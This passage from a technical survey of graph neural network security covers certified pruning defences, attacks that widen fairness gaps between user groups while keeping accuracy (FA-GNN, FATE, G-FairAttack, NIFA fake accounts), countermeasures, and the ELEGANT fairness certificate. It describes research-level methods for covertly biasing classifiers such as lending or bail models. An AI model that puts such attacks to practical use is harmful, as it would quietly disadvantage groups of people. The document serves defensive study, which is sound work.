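Attention raises the same problem inside the network. GNNGuard weights each neighbour by dividing its similarity to the target by the sum of all the neighbours' similarities, so adding a neighbour changes the weights of all the others. In the next layer, the similarities are computed from representations that the attacker has already influenced. GNNev does not model GNNGuard's similarities, divisions and cut-offs, which an exact verifier would need to handle as well as the ordinary layers.

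Black-box smoothing avoids the problem by adding noise to the original graph first and then pruning each noisy copy, so the filter is part of the base classifier, as in AuditVotes. Geisler and colleagues used this approach to certify SVD-GCN and their own diffusion models, in which one link also affects many weights. They also certified a graph attention network, which had certificates against one added link for 7% of nodes on Cora-ML and 2% on Citeseer, fewer than the GCN had on either graph. Their comparison does not include GNNGuard, which dates from the same year, and Lai and colleagues certified neither GNNGuard nor RUNG.

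The order of pruning and adding noise matters because, if a defender prunes first, the certificate covers only changes to the pruned graph. Scholten and colleagues' message-interception scheme removes links first, so they had to assume that the attacker cannot influence the removal.

However, the defence has to run on every noisy copy. This takes little computation for a filter based on fixed features, but for each of the 10,000 copies, SVD-GCN needs a new decomposition and Pro-GNN would need a new training run.

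The most direct recent test of a certified pruning pipeline is of JacAug, the version of Lai and colleagues' repair step that uses the Jaccard index. On Cora-ML with heavy addition noise, JacAug had 73.8% clean accuracy and 67.4% certified accuracy at 20 added links. Smoothed Jaccard-GCN had only 1% certified accuracy at one added link, but the methods differ in more than the filter, since JacAug also adds links and its noise is 200 times as likely to add a given link.

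Lai and colleagues also tested FAEAug, a learned repair step, on the heterophilous graph Actor, using a GNN designed for such graphs. Certified accuracy at 20 deletions rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, but clean accuracy was only about 30% in both cases.

Voting certificates allow the same approach when each link belongs to only one subgraph. If the repair step for each subgraph uses only that subgraph and the fixed features, a changed link still affects at most one vote. With this scheme, repair raised certified accuracy on the Amazon network from 83.0% to 83.6% at 30 changed links.

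AGNNCert's certificate against hijacked and fake accounts does not carry over to a model with a repair step that adds links between similar nodes, although Lai and colleagues write that AGNNCert's certificates carry over without modification. This certificate relies on each account having outgoing links in only one subgraph, and the repair step can give an account outgoing links in all of them. An attacker who copies the target's features onto a hijacked account could then reach the target in every subgraph and influence every vote. The repair step also means that each changed link can alter two votes instead of one. With 100 subgraphs, 30 changed links could alter 60 votes, enough to overturn any majority. A repair step that only deletes links would not give a hijacked account this reach, because it cannot create a new path from the account to the target.

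## Experiments that attack group fairness

The attacks and certificates described so far concern accuracy. An attacker may instead want a model to treat one group worse than another, for example to damage a company's reputation among some of its users or to favour the attacker's own group. A company that monitors only accuracy may not notice such an attack.

### How the gap can widen while accuracy holds

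An attack can raise ΔSP without changing accuracy if it changes which errors fall on which group but keeps the total number of errors the same. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. At first the model wrongly approves 10 people and wrongly rejects 10 in each group. It approves 50 in each, so ΔSP and ΔEO are both zero, and accuracy is 80%. After an attack, it wrongly approves 20 people in the first group and wrongly rejects 20 in the second, with no other errors. Accuracy is still 80%, but the model now approves 70 people in the first group and 30 in the second. ΔSP and ΔEO have both risen to 40 percentage points.

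Hussain, Cao and colleagues make this precise in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*. They keep the sign of the gap, so that a positive value means the model favours group 0, and rewrite it in terms of errors:

$$\mathrm{SPD} = \frac{FP_0-FN_0}{n_0} - \frac{FP_1-FN_1}{n_1} + (b_0-b_1).$$

Here $FP_s$ and $FN_s$ count the wrong approvals and wrong rejections in group $s$, $n_s$ is the group's size, and $b_s$ is the share of the group that truly belongs to the positive class. The usual ΔSP is the absolute value of SPD. An attacker can raise SPD by causing wrong approvals in group 0 or wrong rejections in group 1.

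### Four kinds of added link

Links can cause these errors selectively. Hussain and colleagues sort links into four types by whether the two nodes share a class label and whether they share a sensitive attribute. The last column of the table gives the effect they predict for each type on a graph with class homophily.

| Type | Class label | Sensitive attribute | Predicted effect of adding such links |
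|---|---|---|---|
| DD | Different | Different | Moves the gap in a direction the attacker can choose |
| DE | Different | Same | More errors of both kinds in one group, so the direction is uncertain |
| ED | Same | Different | Fewer errors in both groups, so the direction is uncertain |
| EE | Same | Same | Fewer errors in one group, which moves the gap in a known direction |

In a DD attack on group 1, the attacker links creditworthy members of group 1 to uncreditworthy members of group 0. Message passing makes linked nodes more alike, so the model rejects some creditworthy members of group 1 and approves some uncreditworthy members of group 0. Both errors raise SPD. Linking creditworthy members of group 0 to uncreditworthy members of group 1 lowers SPD instead.

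The prediction does not account for nodes that receive no new links, but it was still accurate on artificial graphs of 4,000 nodes. DD links changed the gap most, EE links changed it less, and DE and ED links had no consistent effect. The effect of DD links weakened when very many were added. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the attacked nodes' neighbourhoods become so unusual that the GCN learns to recognise them.

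The FA-GNN attack adds random links of a chosen type before training. The attacker knows the graph, the sensitive attributes and some of the labels, and uses a surrogate GCN to predict the remaining labels. The experiments used the two Pokec networks and DBLP, a co-authorship network of computer scientists. On DBLP, the model predicts whether someone works on databases, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The attack budgets ranged from 5% to 30% of the links.

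DD links were the most effective type on all three graphs. On Pokec-z, a budget of 10% raised a GCN's ΔSP to about 20 points with no significant loss of accuracy. The attack also worked on FairGNN and NIFTY, two models designed to be fair, and it remained effective when the attacker knew only a tenth of the labels.

The GCN already favoured group 1 on the clean Pokec-z graph. DD links that worsened this bias raised it to 20 points with half the budget needed to reach 20 points in the other direction, because an attack in that direction first has to cancel the existing bias.

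### Choosing links by optimisation

Adding random links of the right type wastes some of the budget. *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces FATE, which looks for the links that widen the gap most once the model has trained on the altered graph. This is Metattack's two-level problem with the gap in place of the attacker's loss. ΔSP jumps whenever a prediction changes, so it has no useful gradient. FATE replaces it with a smooth estimate, in which a node counts almost fully as positive if its predicted probability is well above one half and hardly at all if it is well below. It then computes an approximate gradient for every pair of nodes and changes the highest-scoring pairs in a few large steps.

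Kang and colleagues tested FATE on small extracts of the Pokec networks, with 7,659 and 6,185 users, and on Bail, which links 18,876 criminal defendants with similar records. On Bail, the model predicts bail decisions and the sensitive attribute is race. The table shows a GCN's ΔSP under FATE and under random DD links, in percentage points averaged over five training runs.

| Graph | Clean | DD, 5% | FATE, 5% | DD, 10% | FATE, 10% | DD, 25% | FATE, 25% |
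|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 7.1 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 23.3 | 12.1 |
| Pokec-z | 6.6 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| Bail | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 |

FATE raised ΔSP in every case, though the increase of 0.1 on Pokec-z at the 5% budget is far smaller than the variation between runs. Random DD links sometimes lowered ΔSP, but on the Pokec graphs they raised it much more than FATE did at budgets of 10% and above. FATE's advantage is that it hardly changed accuracy. At the 25% budget, accuracy under FATE rose slightly on both Pokec graphs and fell by one point on Bail, while DD links lowered it by one to three points.

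Kang and colleagues attribute this partly to the inner problem, which trains the model to classify well on the altered graph. But Metattack has the same inner problem and still lowers accuracy a great deal. The choice of target probably matters more, since errors that leave the gap unchanged do not advance FATE's objective.

The appendix to *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (2024) reports that FATE also works against FairGNN, which trains against a second network that predicts the sensitive attribute. On Pokec-z, FairGNN's ΔSP rose from 7.0 to 10.4 at a 20% budget. However, FairGNN was no fairer than the plain GCN in this set-up before the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well a working fairness method resists attack.

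G-FairAttack, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, makes stealth an explicit constraint:

$$\big|\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(A)-\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(A')\big|\le\epsilon.$$

The attacker may change the surrogate's training loss by at most $\epsilon$, which is set to 5% of the original loss. This limits the change in accuracy only indirectly. G-FairAttack chooses which links to change without using gradients. It calculates how much each promising change would actually widen the gap, subtracts a penalty for any change in the training loss, makes the change with the highest score and repeats.

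The attacker does not know which fairness method the model uses, if any, so it trains the surrogate to minimise the total difference between the two groups' distributions of predicted scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that this difference is an upper bound on two common fairness penalties, and on a third under an extra condition. A surrogate trained this way should therefore resemble many kinds of fair model.

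The experiments used a Facebook network of 1,045 users, where the model predicts type of education and the sensitive attribute is gender. The next table shows the results when the attacker changed 5% of the links before training. "Regularised GCN" adds a penalty on ΔSP to the training loss, and EDITS removes bias from the graph and features before training. The adapted Metattack maximises ΔSP instead of the classification loss.

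| Model | ΔSP, clean | ΔSP, G-FairAttack | ΔSP, adapted Metattack | Accuracy, clean → G-FairAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.33 | 14.99 | 33.33 | 80.25 → 78.55 |
| Regularised GCN | 4.63 | 15.65 | 9.45 | 80.41 → 77.95 |
| FairGNN | 2.71 | 10.64 | 3.86 | 80.36 → 77.92 |
| EDITS | 1.36 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 79.62 → 81.95 |

G-FairAttack more than doubled the GCN's ΔSP, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points, equivalent to about five of the 314 test users. It was the strongest attack on the three fairness-aware models. After the attack, the regularised GCN was no fairer than the ordinary one.

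Against the plain GCN, the adapted Metattack was far stronger than G-FairAttack and reduced accuracy less, even though it had no constraint on the training loss. On the small Pokec-z graph, it raised the GCN's ΔSP from 8.39 to 44.90 while accuracy fell from 61.5% to 60.1%. G-FairAttack instead lowered ΔSP to 6.15. Zhang and colleagues explain that G-FairAttack's surrogate includes a fairness penalty, so it poorly matches a model without one.

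Metattack's large effect is surprising because FATE uses nearly the same idea but barely changed ΔSP on that graph at the same budget. One possible reason is that Metattack recomputes its gradient after every link, while FATE made its changes in three steps. Zhang and colleagues also trained on 13% of the nodes, while Kang and colleagues trained on half. The small effect of one fairness attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

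The third graph, Credit, has 30,000 credit-card users, with links between those whose spending is similar, and age is the sensitive attribute. With a budget of 1%, G-FairAttack raised the GCN's ΔSP only from 10.61 to 10.87, well within the variation between runs, while random DD links raised it to 18.58.

Evasion attacks also worked but did less damage. With 5% of Facebook's links changed after training, G-FairAttack raised the GCN's ΔSP from 5.30 to 8.13, while accuracy stayed at about 81%.

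Both methods chose links differently from FA-GNN. FATE mostly added links, many of them within the smaller class or the smaller group. In the Facebook poisoning attack, G-FairAttack's changes were 32% EE, 29% ED, 19% DE and 20% DD, and on Pokec the four types were almost equally common. Random pairs of users in the full Pokec-z network would give similar shares, so a link's type is apparently of little use in predicting whether this attack would choose it. Zhang and colleagues argue that G-FairAttack is harder to defend against because it follows no fixed pattern.

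### Attacks through fake accounts

All these attacks change links between existing users. *Are Your Models Still Fair?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced NIFA, a poisoning attack that adds fake accounts instead. The attacker knows the graph, labels and sensitive attributes, but not the model.

NIFA first looks for users whose classification is easy to change. It trains a GNN that randomly switches off some of its parameters, runs it 20 times and measures how much each user's prediction varies. It targets the half of each group whose predictions vary most. NIFA then assigns half of the fake accounts to each group and links each account only to targets in its group.

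Finally, the method chooses the fake accounts' features by gradient descent, alternating with further training of a surrogate GCN. The objective penalises classification errors and rewards both a wide gap in predictions and a large difference between the features of the two sets of fake accounts, so that each group receives its own misleading message. The features stay within the range found among real users, so a simple outlier check would not catch them.

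On the full Pokec-z network of 67,796 users, NIFA added 102 fake accounts with 50 links each. The accounts equal 1% of the labelled users and 0.15% of all users, and their links equal 0.8% of the existing links. The fake accounts are more conspicuous than these figures suggest, because they have many more links than the average user. Luo and colleagues describe 50 as the average number of links, but their totals imply about 18 per user.

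The table gives ΔSP before and after the attack, averaged over five runs. GraphSAGE is a standard GNN that handles a node's own data separately from its neighbours'. FairVGNN hides features that reveal the sensitive attribute, and FairSIN adds information to the messages to neutralise that attribute.

| Model | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 7.1 → 17.4 | 0.9 → 10.1 | 3.8 → 13.5 |
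| GraphSAGE | 4.3 → 6.2 | 1.7 → 3.3 | 4.3 → 10.2 |
| FairGNN | 1.9 → 5.7 | 1.4 → 6.1 | 2.0 → 5.9 |
| FairVGNN | 3.8 → 11.0 | 1.9 → 3.5 | 1.9 → 8.0 |
| FairSIN | 1.7 → 9.5 | 0.4 → 11.8 | 0.2 → 10.9 |

On Pokec-z, NIFA raised the GCN's ΔSP from 7.13 to 17.36 and its ΔEO from 5.10 to 15.59, while lowering accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.5%. The smaller group makes up about 36% of users, so an attack that only added errors would have lowered accuracy by at least 3.6 points to widen the gap this much. NIFA must therefore have corrected some errors too. The attack was easier to notice on DBLP, where the GCN's accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

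The fairness-aware models also became much less fair. Before the attack, FairSIN had the smallest gap of the five models on all three graphs, but afterwards its gap on Pokec-n was wider than the plain GCN's. FairGNN's results on that graph varied so much between runs that its average is unreliable.

FA-GNN and NIFA both reduce group fairness, but FA-GNN's DD links join people from different groups, while NIFA keeps its messages within each group and so increases homophily in the sensitive attribute. When Luo and colleagues let NIFA's fake accounts link to both groups, the attack became clearly weaker. Whether more links between groups improve fairness therefore also depends on the labels and features of the people they join.

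Luo and colleagues gave NIFA and rival attacks the same number of links, and NIFA widened the fairness gap most on all three graphs. This limit put FA-GNN at a disadvantage, because its designers used budgets of at least 5%. On the full Pokec networks, FATE ran out of memory and G-FairAttack did not finish within three days. A later replication, *Reassessing Fairness* (2025), confirmed that NIFA harms fairness in standard GNNs while preserving accuracy, but only partly supported the claim that it outperforms other attacks.

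Some newer fairness attacks target models that do not use graphs. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents an attack that adds poisoned examples to the training data of ordinary classifiers and works even if the model is not differentiable. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues on collaborative learning, in which several parties train a shared model. That attack increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. Percentage increases are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the original gap. For example, NIFA increased the GCN's ΔSP by 143% on Pokec-z and by over 1,000% on Pokec-n, although the rise in percentage points was larger on Pokec-z.

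### When an attack lowers ΔSP

Several attacks made the model look fairer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the small Pokec-z graph, DD links lowered the GCN's ΔSP from 7.13 to 1.57 under evasion and from 8.39 to 2.46 under poisoning. Kang and colleagues saw a similar drop at a 5% budget, but at 10% ΔSP was twice its original value.

The likely explanation is that ΔSP ignores the sign of the gap. If the signed gap starts at −7 points and the attack pushes it upwards, a small attack might bring it to +2 and a larger one to +13. ΔSP would then fall from 7 to 2 before rising to 13, and someone who tested only the small attack would conclude that these links improve fairness.

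Attacks on accuracy can also raise or lower ΔSP. Hussain and colleagues found that PR-BCD greatly reduced a GCN's accuracy but had little effect on ΔSP. Luo and colleagues tested three attacks that add fake accounts to reduce accuracy, and found larger changes in ΔSP. The table shows their results for a GCN on the full Pokec networks.

| Attack | Aim | Pokec-z: accuracy | Pokec-z: ΔSP | Pokec-n: accuracy | Pokec-n: ΔSP |
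|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.2% | 7.1 | 70.9% | 0.9 |
| AFGSM | Accuracy | 67.0% | 3.1 | 68.2% | 5.4 |
| TDGIA | Accuracy | 62.2% | 1.7 | 63.6% | 7.3 |
| G2A2C | Accuracy | 39.4% | 6.9 | 34.3% | 2.2 |
| FA-GNN | Fairness | 69.8% | 6.6 | 70.8% | 2.6 |
| NIFA | Fairness | 70.5% | 17.4 | 70.1% | 10.1 |

TDGIA lowered ΔSP on Pokec-z and raised it on Pokec-n. The models' different starting values may partly explain this. ΔSP cannot fall below zero, so a model that starts at 0.9 can improve only slightly, and almost any disturbance will raise its score. Loss of information could also explain the fall on Pokec-z, since a classifier that guesses at random has an expected ΔSP of zero.

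After the G2A2C attack on Pokec-z, the model was wrong about most users, yet its ΔSP was slightly better than the clean model's.

A very low ΔSP can be a sign of error. In Hussain and colleagues' data, the two groups belong to the positive class at slightly different rates, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of about 4.2 points on Pokec-z and about 3.1 on Pokec-n. TDGIA's 1.7 on Pokec-z and the clean GCN's 0.9 on Pokec-n are both below these values.

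Adding ΔEO does not fully solve the problem, because ΔEO ignores errors on people in the negative class. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FairGSE* that existing fairness-aware GNNs can do well on both measures, with acceptable accuracy, while wrongly labelling a very large share of the negative class as positive. In fraud detection, that could mean accusing many honest customers, at similar rates in both groups.

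Accuracy and each group's rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections would reveal most of these cases. The sign of the gap also matters, because an attack that moved the gap from −7 to +7 points would put a different group at a disadvantage without changing ΔSP.

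## Whether defences and certificates protect fairness

A direct test of whether a defence protects fairness would attack a model's fairness with and without the defence and compare ΔSP or ΔEO. There is little evidence of this kind, so most of the evidence below is indirect. The defences Jaccard-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and RUNG were tested for accuracy, and the main experiments on the fairness attacks FA-GNN, FATE, G-FairAttack and NIFA used ordinary GNNs and models designed to be fair.

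### Measurements on robust and attention-based models

In *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured ΔSP, in percentage points, for Jaccard-GCN and SimP-GCN, both of which use feature similarity. They used three graphs, apparently without an attack. German Credit has 1,000 bank clients, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The other two, Recidivism and Credit Defaulter, are versions of the Bail and Credit graphs used to test FATE and G-FairAttack.

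| Graph | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SimP-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 37.4 | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| Recidivism | 10.1 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Credit Defaulter | 11.1 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

The Jaccard filter had a smaller gap than the GCN on all three graphs, but the difference exceeds the spread of the runs only on German Credit. The comparison doesn't include accuracy for the two robust models, and a low ΔSP means little without it. The links in these graphs already join people with similar records, so the results may not carry over to friendship networks.

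Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary graph attention, which reweights messages but is not a robust defence. They attacked their Facebook network before training a GAT on it. Metattack, adapted to widen the gap between groups, raised the GAT's ΔSP from 8.1 to 74.6 and its ΔEO from 4.3 to 70.3, while accuracy stayed at 69%. The same attack raised the GCN's ΔSP to 33.3, so learned attention weights gave no protection.

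The Facebook results need some care because several models scored exactly 78.66% in every run, with a ΔSP and ΔEO of exactly zero. These models almost certainly put everyone in the same class. The unattacked GAT scored lower, at 69%, and the GCN scored only slightly higher, at about 80%.

GraphSAGE reached 92% on the same network. Its ΔSP rose only from 16.8 to 19.2 under the adapted Metattack and to 18.9 under G-FairAttack. GraphSAGE was therefore much more stable than the GCN or the GAT, but it started with a wider gap. A defence that kept every prediction unchanged would also keep any unfairness the model already had.

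### How pruning could widen or narrow the gap

Pruning could affect fairness in two opposite ways. Both are inferences from how the filters and attacks work, not experimental findings.

First, a filter may remove links between groups. Luo and colleagues define a node's homophily ratio as the share of its neighbours that belong to its own group, and associate a higher ratio with more bias because the node then receives more information tied to its group. NIFA is designed to raise this ratio. If a node has $d$ neighbours, $k$ of them in its own group, then $n$ fake accounts linked only to that group raise the ratio from $k/d$ to $(k+n)/(d+n)$. Deleting $m$ links to the other group raises it to $k/(d-m)$. For a node with six neighbours, four of them in its own group, deleting one link to the other group raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.8. NIFA would need four fake accounts to produce the same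 increase.

A similarity filter has this effect if linked people from different groups tend to have less similar features than linked people from the same group.

The second possibility is that the filter removes the attacker's links. Hussain and colleagues' most effective links were of the DD type, which joins people who differ in both class and group. Such people often have different features too, so a similarity filter would delete many of these links.

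A small graph can show both effects. Eight people apply for loans, four in each of two regions. In each region, two would repay and two would default. The model averages each person's score with their neighbours' scores and approves anyone whose mean is positive. All four defaulters score −4, and the two repayers in region 0 score 1. In each region, the two repayers are linked to each other, and so are the two defaulters. Each repayer in region 0 is also linked to a different repayer in region 1. The attacker links each repayer in region 1 to a different defaulter in region 0. The filter deletes any link between people whose scores differ by more than 1.

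The result depends on the scores of the good applicants in region 1. They also score 1 in case A, but score −0.4 in case B, perhaps because they have short credit histories, although they are just as likely to repay.

| Graph | ΔSP, case A | ΔSP, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, filtered | 0 | 50 |
| Attacked | 50 | 50 |
| Attacked, filtered | 0 | 50 |

In case A, the attack lowers the mean for each good applicant in region 1 from 1 to (1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25, and the model rejects both. The filter deletes the hostile links, and the model approves them again.

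In case B, the same applicants have a mean of (−0.4 − 0.4 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.07 on the clean graph. They are approved only because of their links to region 0. The filter deletes those links because they join people whose scores differ by 1.4, so the model rejects both applicants even without an attack. Under attack, the filter removes every hostile link, but ΔSP stays at 50 points. Wherever ΔSP is 50 in the table, ΔEO is 100 and accuracy is 75%.

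The filter raised homophily in both cases. In case A under attack, the share of links within a region rose from four of eight to four of six, and the gap closed. In case B without an attack, it rose from four of six to four of four, and the gap opened. The homophily ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to the filter's effect on the gap. That effect depends on whether the deleted links carried information that one group's features lacked.

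On Pokec-z, only about 5% of links join users from different regions. Deleting all of them would raise the share of links within regions from 95% to 100%, while a DD attack with a budget of 5% would double the number of links between regions. This suggests that filtering would do more good than harm there against FA-GNN, though the few genuine links between regions may matter a lot to the users who have them. The balance is worse against NIFA because its fake accounts each link to a single group, so a filter that mostly removes links between groups would leave NIFA's links in place.

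GNNGuard's similarity weights should have milder versions of both effects, because they shrink the messages on dissimilar links before deleting any. A defender can check for the harmful effect by measuring ΔSP on the clean graph with and without the filter.

### Countermeasures that researchers have tried

EDITS has the most test results of any countermeasure, although it was designed to reduce bias rather than to resist attacks. It learns new links and features that make the two groups' distributions as close as possible in Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution has to move to match the other). An ordinary GNN then trains on the result. Because EDITS rewires the graph after the attack, it may undo some of the attacker's changes.

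The table shows ΔSP, in percentage points, from Zhang and colleagues' poisoning tests, which changed 5% of the links. Every column uses a GCN as the underlying model.

| Attack | Facebook, GCN | Facebook, EDITS | Pokec-z, GCN | Pokec-z, EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| Random changes | 4.2 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| FA-GNN | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Adapted Metattack | 33.3 | 4.5 | 44.9 | 2.8 |
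| G-FairAttack | 15.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

The best evidence for any countermeasure here comes from the adapted Metattack, under which the gap stayed below 5 points on both graphs with EDITS. Accuracy with EDITS was slightly higher than the attacked GCN's. In the evasion tests on Pokec-z, random changes and FA-GNN had no measurable effect on EDITS, but G-FairAttack raised its ΔSP from 1.9 to 4.3.

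However, these attacks were not tailored to EDITS, and its protection depended on the GNN. On Facebook, with GraphSAGE instead of the GCN, EDITS lowered the clean ΔSP from 16.8 to 4.6, but random changes to 5% of the links raised it back to 16.7. G-FairAttack raised it only slightly higher, to 17.6. After random changes, GraphSAGE with EDITS was no fairer than plain GraphSAGE, which had a ΔSP of 15.9.

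Zhang and colleagues argue that EDITS with a strict setting would turn any two attacked versions of a graph into very similar graphs. That would make it a strong defence, but accuracy would fall because little of the original structure would remain. In the extreme case, the resulting graph wouldn't depend on the input links at all.

Fair training also gave some protection in one case, Kang and colleagues' tests on the small Pokec graphs. FairGNN and the plain GCN both started with a ΔSP of about 7 points. Adding random DD links equal to 25% of the existing links raised ΔSP on Pokec-z to 14.0 for FairGNN and 22.3 for the GCN, and on Pokec-n to 14.2 and 23.3. FairGNN's increase was thus roughly half the GCN's, though its accuracy on both graphs fell by three to five points. FairGNN gave no such protection on Bail, where a 10% budget raised its ΔSP to 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the GCN.

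Another suggestion, from Zhang and colleagues, is to randomly delete some DD and EE links, which an attacker is likely to add because Hussain and colleagues found that they change the gap most. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they point out that it would not stop G-FairAttack, which uses all four types. It could also remove many genuine links, because EE links (same class and same group) are the most common genuine links in a network with both kinds of homophily. The defender would also have to guess the type of most links, because most labels are unknown.

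They also outline a defence that runs their attack in reverse, looking for the link changes that most reduce the gap without raising the training loss by more than a set amount. This defence is also untested, but it is appealing because it would repair damage from any source, including bias already in the original graph.

Luo and colleagues tested masking, a simple defence against NIFA. Because NIFA targets users whose classification is uncertain, the defence leaves the most uncertain nodes out of the training labels after the attack. The researchers masked 10% to 60% of the training nodes on Pokec-z and trained a GCN on the rest. Masking more nodes reduced the damage from NIFA and changed accuracy little, but ΔSP and ΔEO stayed clearly above their clean levels of 7.1 and 5.1 points. One likely reason is that masking removes only labels, so the fake accounts and their links stay in the graph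 and still send misleading messages to the users they target.

Masking also relies on knowing how the attacker chooses targets. An attacker who expected masking could link the fake accounts to users whom the model classifies with more certainty. When Luo and colleagues made NIFA choose its targets at random, the attack was weaker but still widened the fairness gap.

Their other two suggestions are to strengthen the flow of information between groups and to monitor fairness as well as accuracy. A similarity filter may do the opposite of the first. Adding links between groups could also backfire if the links ignore class, as the DD attacks show. Monitoring can't prevent an attack, but it can reveal one that leaves accuracy unchanged. A sudden rise in ΔSP after an update is a reason to inspect recent accounts and links. This works only if the company tracks the affected groups, and an attacker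 could target an attribute it doesn't track.

### Edge attacks on the fairness of recommendations

A recommender system's graph links users to the items they have watched, heard or bought, and the model predicts the missing links. In *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) attacked three recommender GNNs (GCMC, LightGCN and NGCF) by adding or deleting links. They used MovieLens-1M (about a million film ratings), a music dataset with 268 listeners, and an insurance dataset with 346 customers and only 20 products.

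They measured both consumer and provider fairness. Consumer fairness compares recommendation quality between men and women, or between younger and older users. Provider fairness compares how often the system shows the most popular fifth of items with how often it shows the rest, adjusting for the size of each group.

The attack gives every candidate link an adjustable number and changes the link when that number crosses a threshold. It uses gradients to widen the chosen gap, with a penalty for each change. Boratto and colleagues made the attacker unusually strong, with full access to the model, the correct answers for the test data and no fixed limit on the number of changes. They did not retrain the models on the altered graphs, so the results apply more to evasion than to poisoning.

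Consumer fairness was easy to damage. On MovieLens, adding links and deleting links each increased LightGCN's gap in precision between groups by more than 1,000%. Precision gaps can't exceed 1, so the original gap must have been below 0.1. Provider fairness often changed little, but that isn't always a sign of robustness. On the music dataset, the original recommendations already favoured popular items almost as much as the measure allows, so an attack could make them only slightly less fair.

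Deleting links widened the gaps more reliably than adding links, which sometimes narrowed them. Attacks on the accuracy of node classifiers, by contrast, mostly add links. The successful deletions mainly removed links from the group that already received worse recommendations. NGCF was the least sensitive model for consumer fairness, which Boratto and colleagues attribute to the extra transformations it applies to messages.

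They tested no defences, but the finding on deletions is relevant to pruning because a filter also deletes links. A filter that deleted more of the disadvantaged group's links would cause some of the same harm as the attack. Whether filters do this in practice is an open question.

### ELEGANT, a certificate for the gap itself

ELEGANT, from Dong and colleagues, is a certificate for fairness instead of for single predictions. Randomised smoothing can certify only an answer that comes from a vote, and ΔSP is a number. ELEGANT gets round this by asking a yes-or-no question: is the gap below a chosen threshold $\eta$? Its bias indicator runs the trained GNN $f$ on the whole graph and returns

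$$g(A,X) = \mathbb 1\big[\pi(f(A,X)) < \eta\big],$$

where $\pi$ is ΔSP or ΔEO on the test nodes. The certificate has to show that the answer stays 1.

The attacker acts after training and can change the features and links of a known set of vulnerable nodes. To cover features, ELEGANT adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features of those nodes, many times over, and takes a majority vote of the indicator. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies returns 1, the vote cannot change under any feature changes whose total size (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most

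$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(1-p)\Big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified size is 0.64.

ELEGANT adds a second layer of noise to the links. For each vulnerable node, it leaves every possible link as it is with probability $\beta$ and flips it otherwise, deleting an existing link or adding a missing one. It repeats the whole feature vote on each noisy graph and records the share of graphs on which the vote returns 1. The certified edge budget is the largest number of link changes for which this share provably stays above one half.

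The proof is the likelihood-ratio argument used for node predictions. Suppose $\beta=0.9$ and the feature vote returns 1 on 96% of the noisy graphs. If the attacker changes one link, that share cannot fall below 64%, so the answer is certified. With two changed links it could fall to 16%, which is too low for a certificate.

ELEGANT takes the smallest feature budget over the noisy graphs so that the feature guarantee holds regardless of the link noise. It then collects the predictions from all the noisy graphs whose feature vote returned 1 and outputs the fairest set. If the votes are too close, it abstains.

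Dong and colleagues drew 100 test sets from the held-out nodes of each graph and reported the share that ELEGANT could certify. They set the limit $\eta$ at 25% above the plain model's gap. The table gives the results for a GCN, with the resulting limit.

| Graph | Accuracy, GCN → ELEGANT | ΔSP, GCN → ELEGANT | Certified limit on ΔSP | Test sets certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 59.6% → 58.2% | 37.4 → 3.5 | about 47 | 96.3% |
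| Recidivism | 90.5% → 89.6% | 10.1 → 9.6 | about 13 | 96.0% |
| Credit Defaulter | 65.8% → 65.2% | 11.1 → 7.3 | about 14 | 92.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and ELEGANT certified over 90% of the test sets in each case. With two other GNNs, it certified between 89.5% and 99.3%. With a GCN, it certified 90.5% on Pokec-z and 94.0% on Pokec-n, and ΔSP again fell.

The guaranteed limits are much higher than the measured gaps. On German Credit, the certificate guarantees only that ΔSP will stay below about 47 points, which would still allow a severe disparity. The measured ΔSP was 3.5 points, but the certificate does not guarantee a value that low. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the noise, which blurs the differences between groups, and partly to choosing the fairest of many outputs.

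The certified edge budgets are also tiny. On Credit Defaulter, which has 1.4 million links, no test set had a certified budget above eight changes, even with the heaviest noise ($\beta=0.6$), and the maximum was two with $\beta=0.9$. NIFA added about 5,100 links to the full Pokec-z network, and G-FairAttack changed about 2,000 links in its version of the credit-card graph. The certificate does not cover either attack or any attack of similar size.

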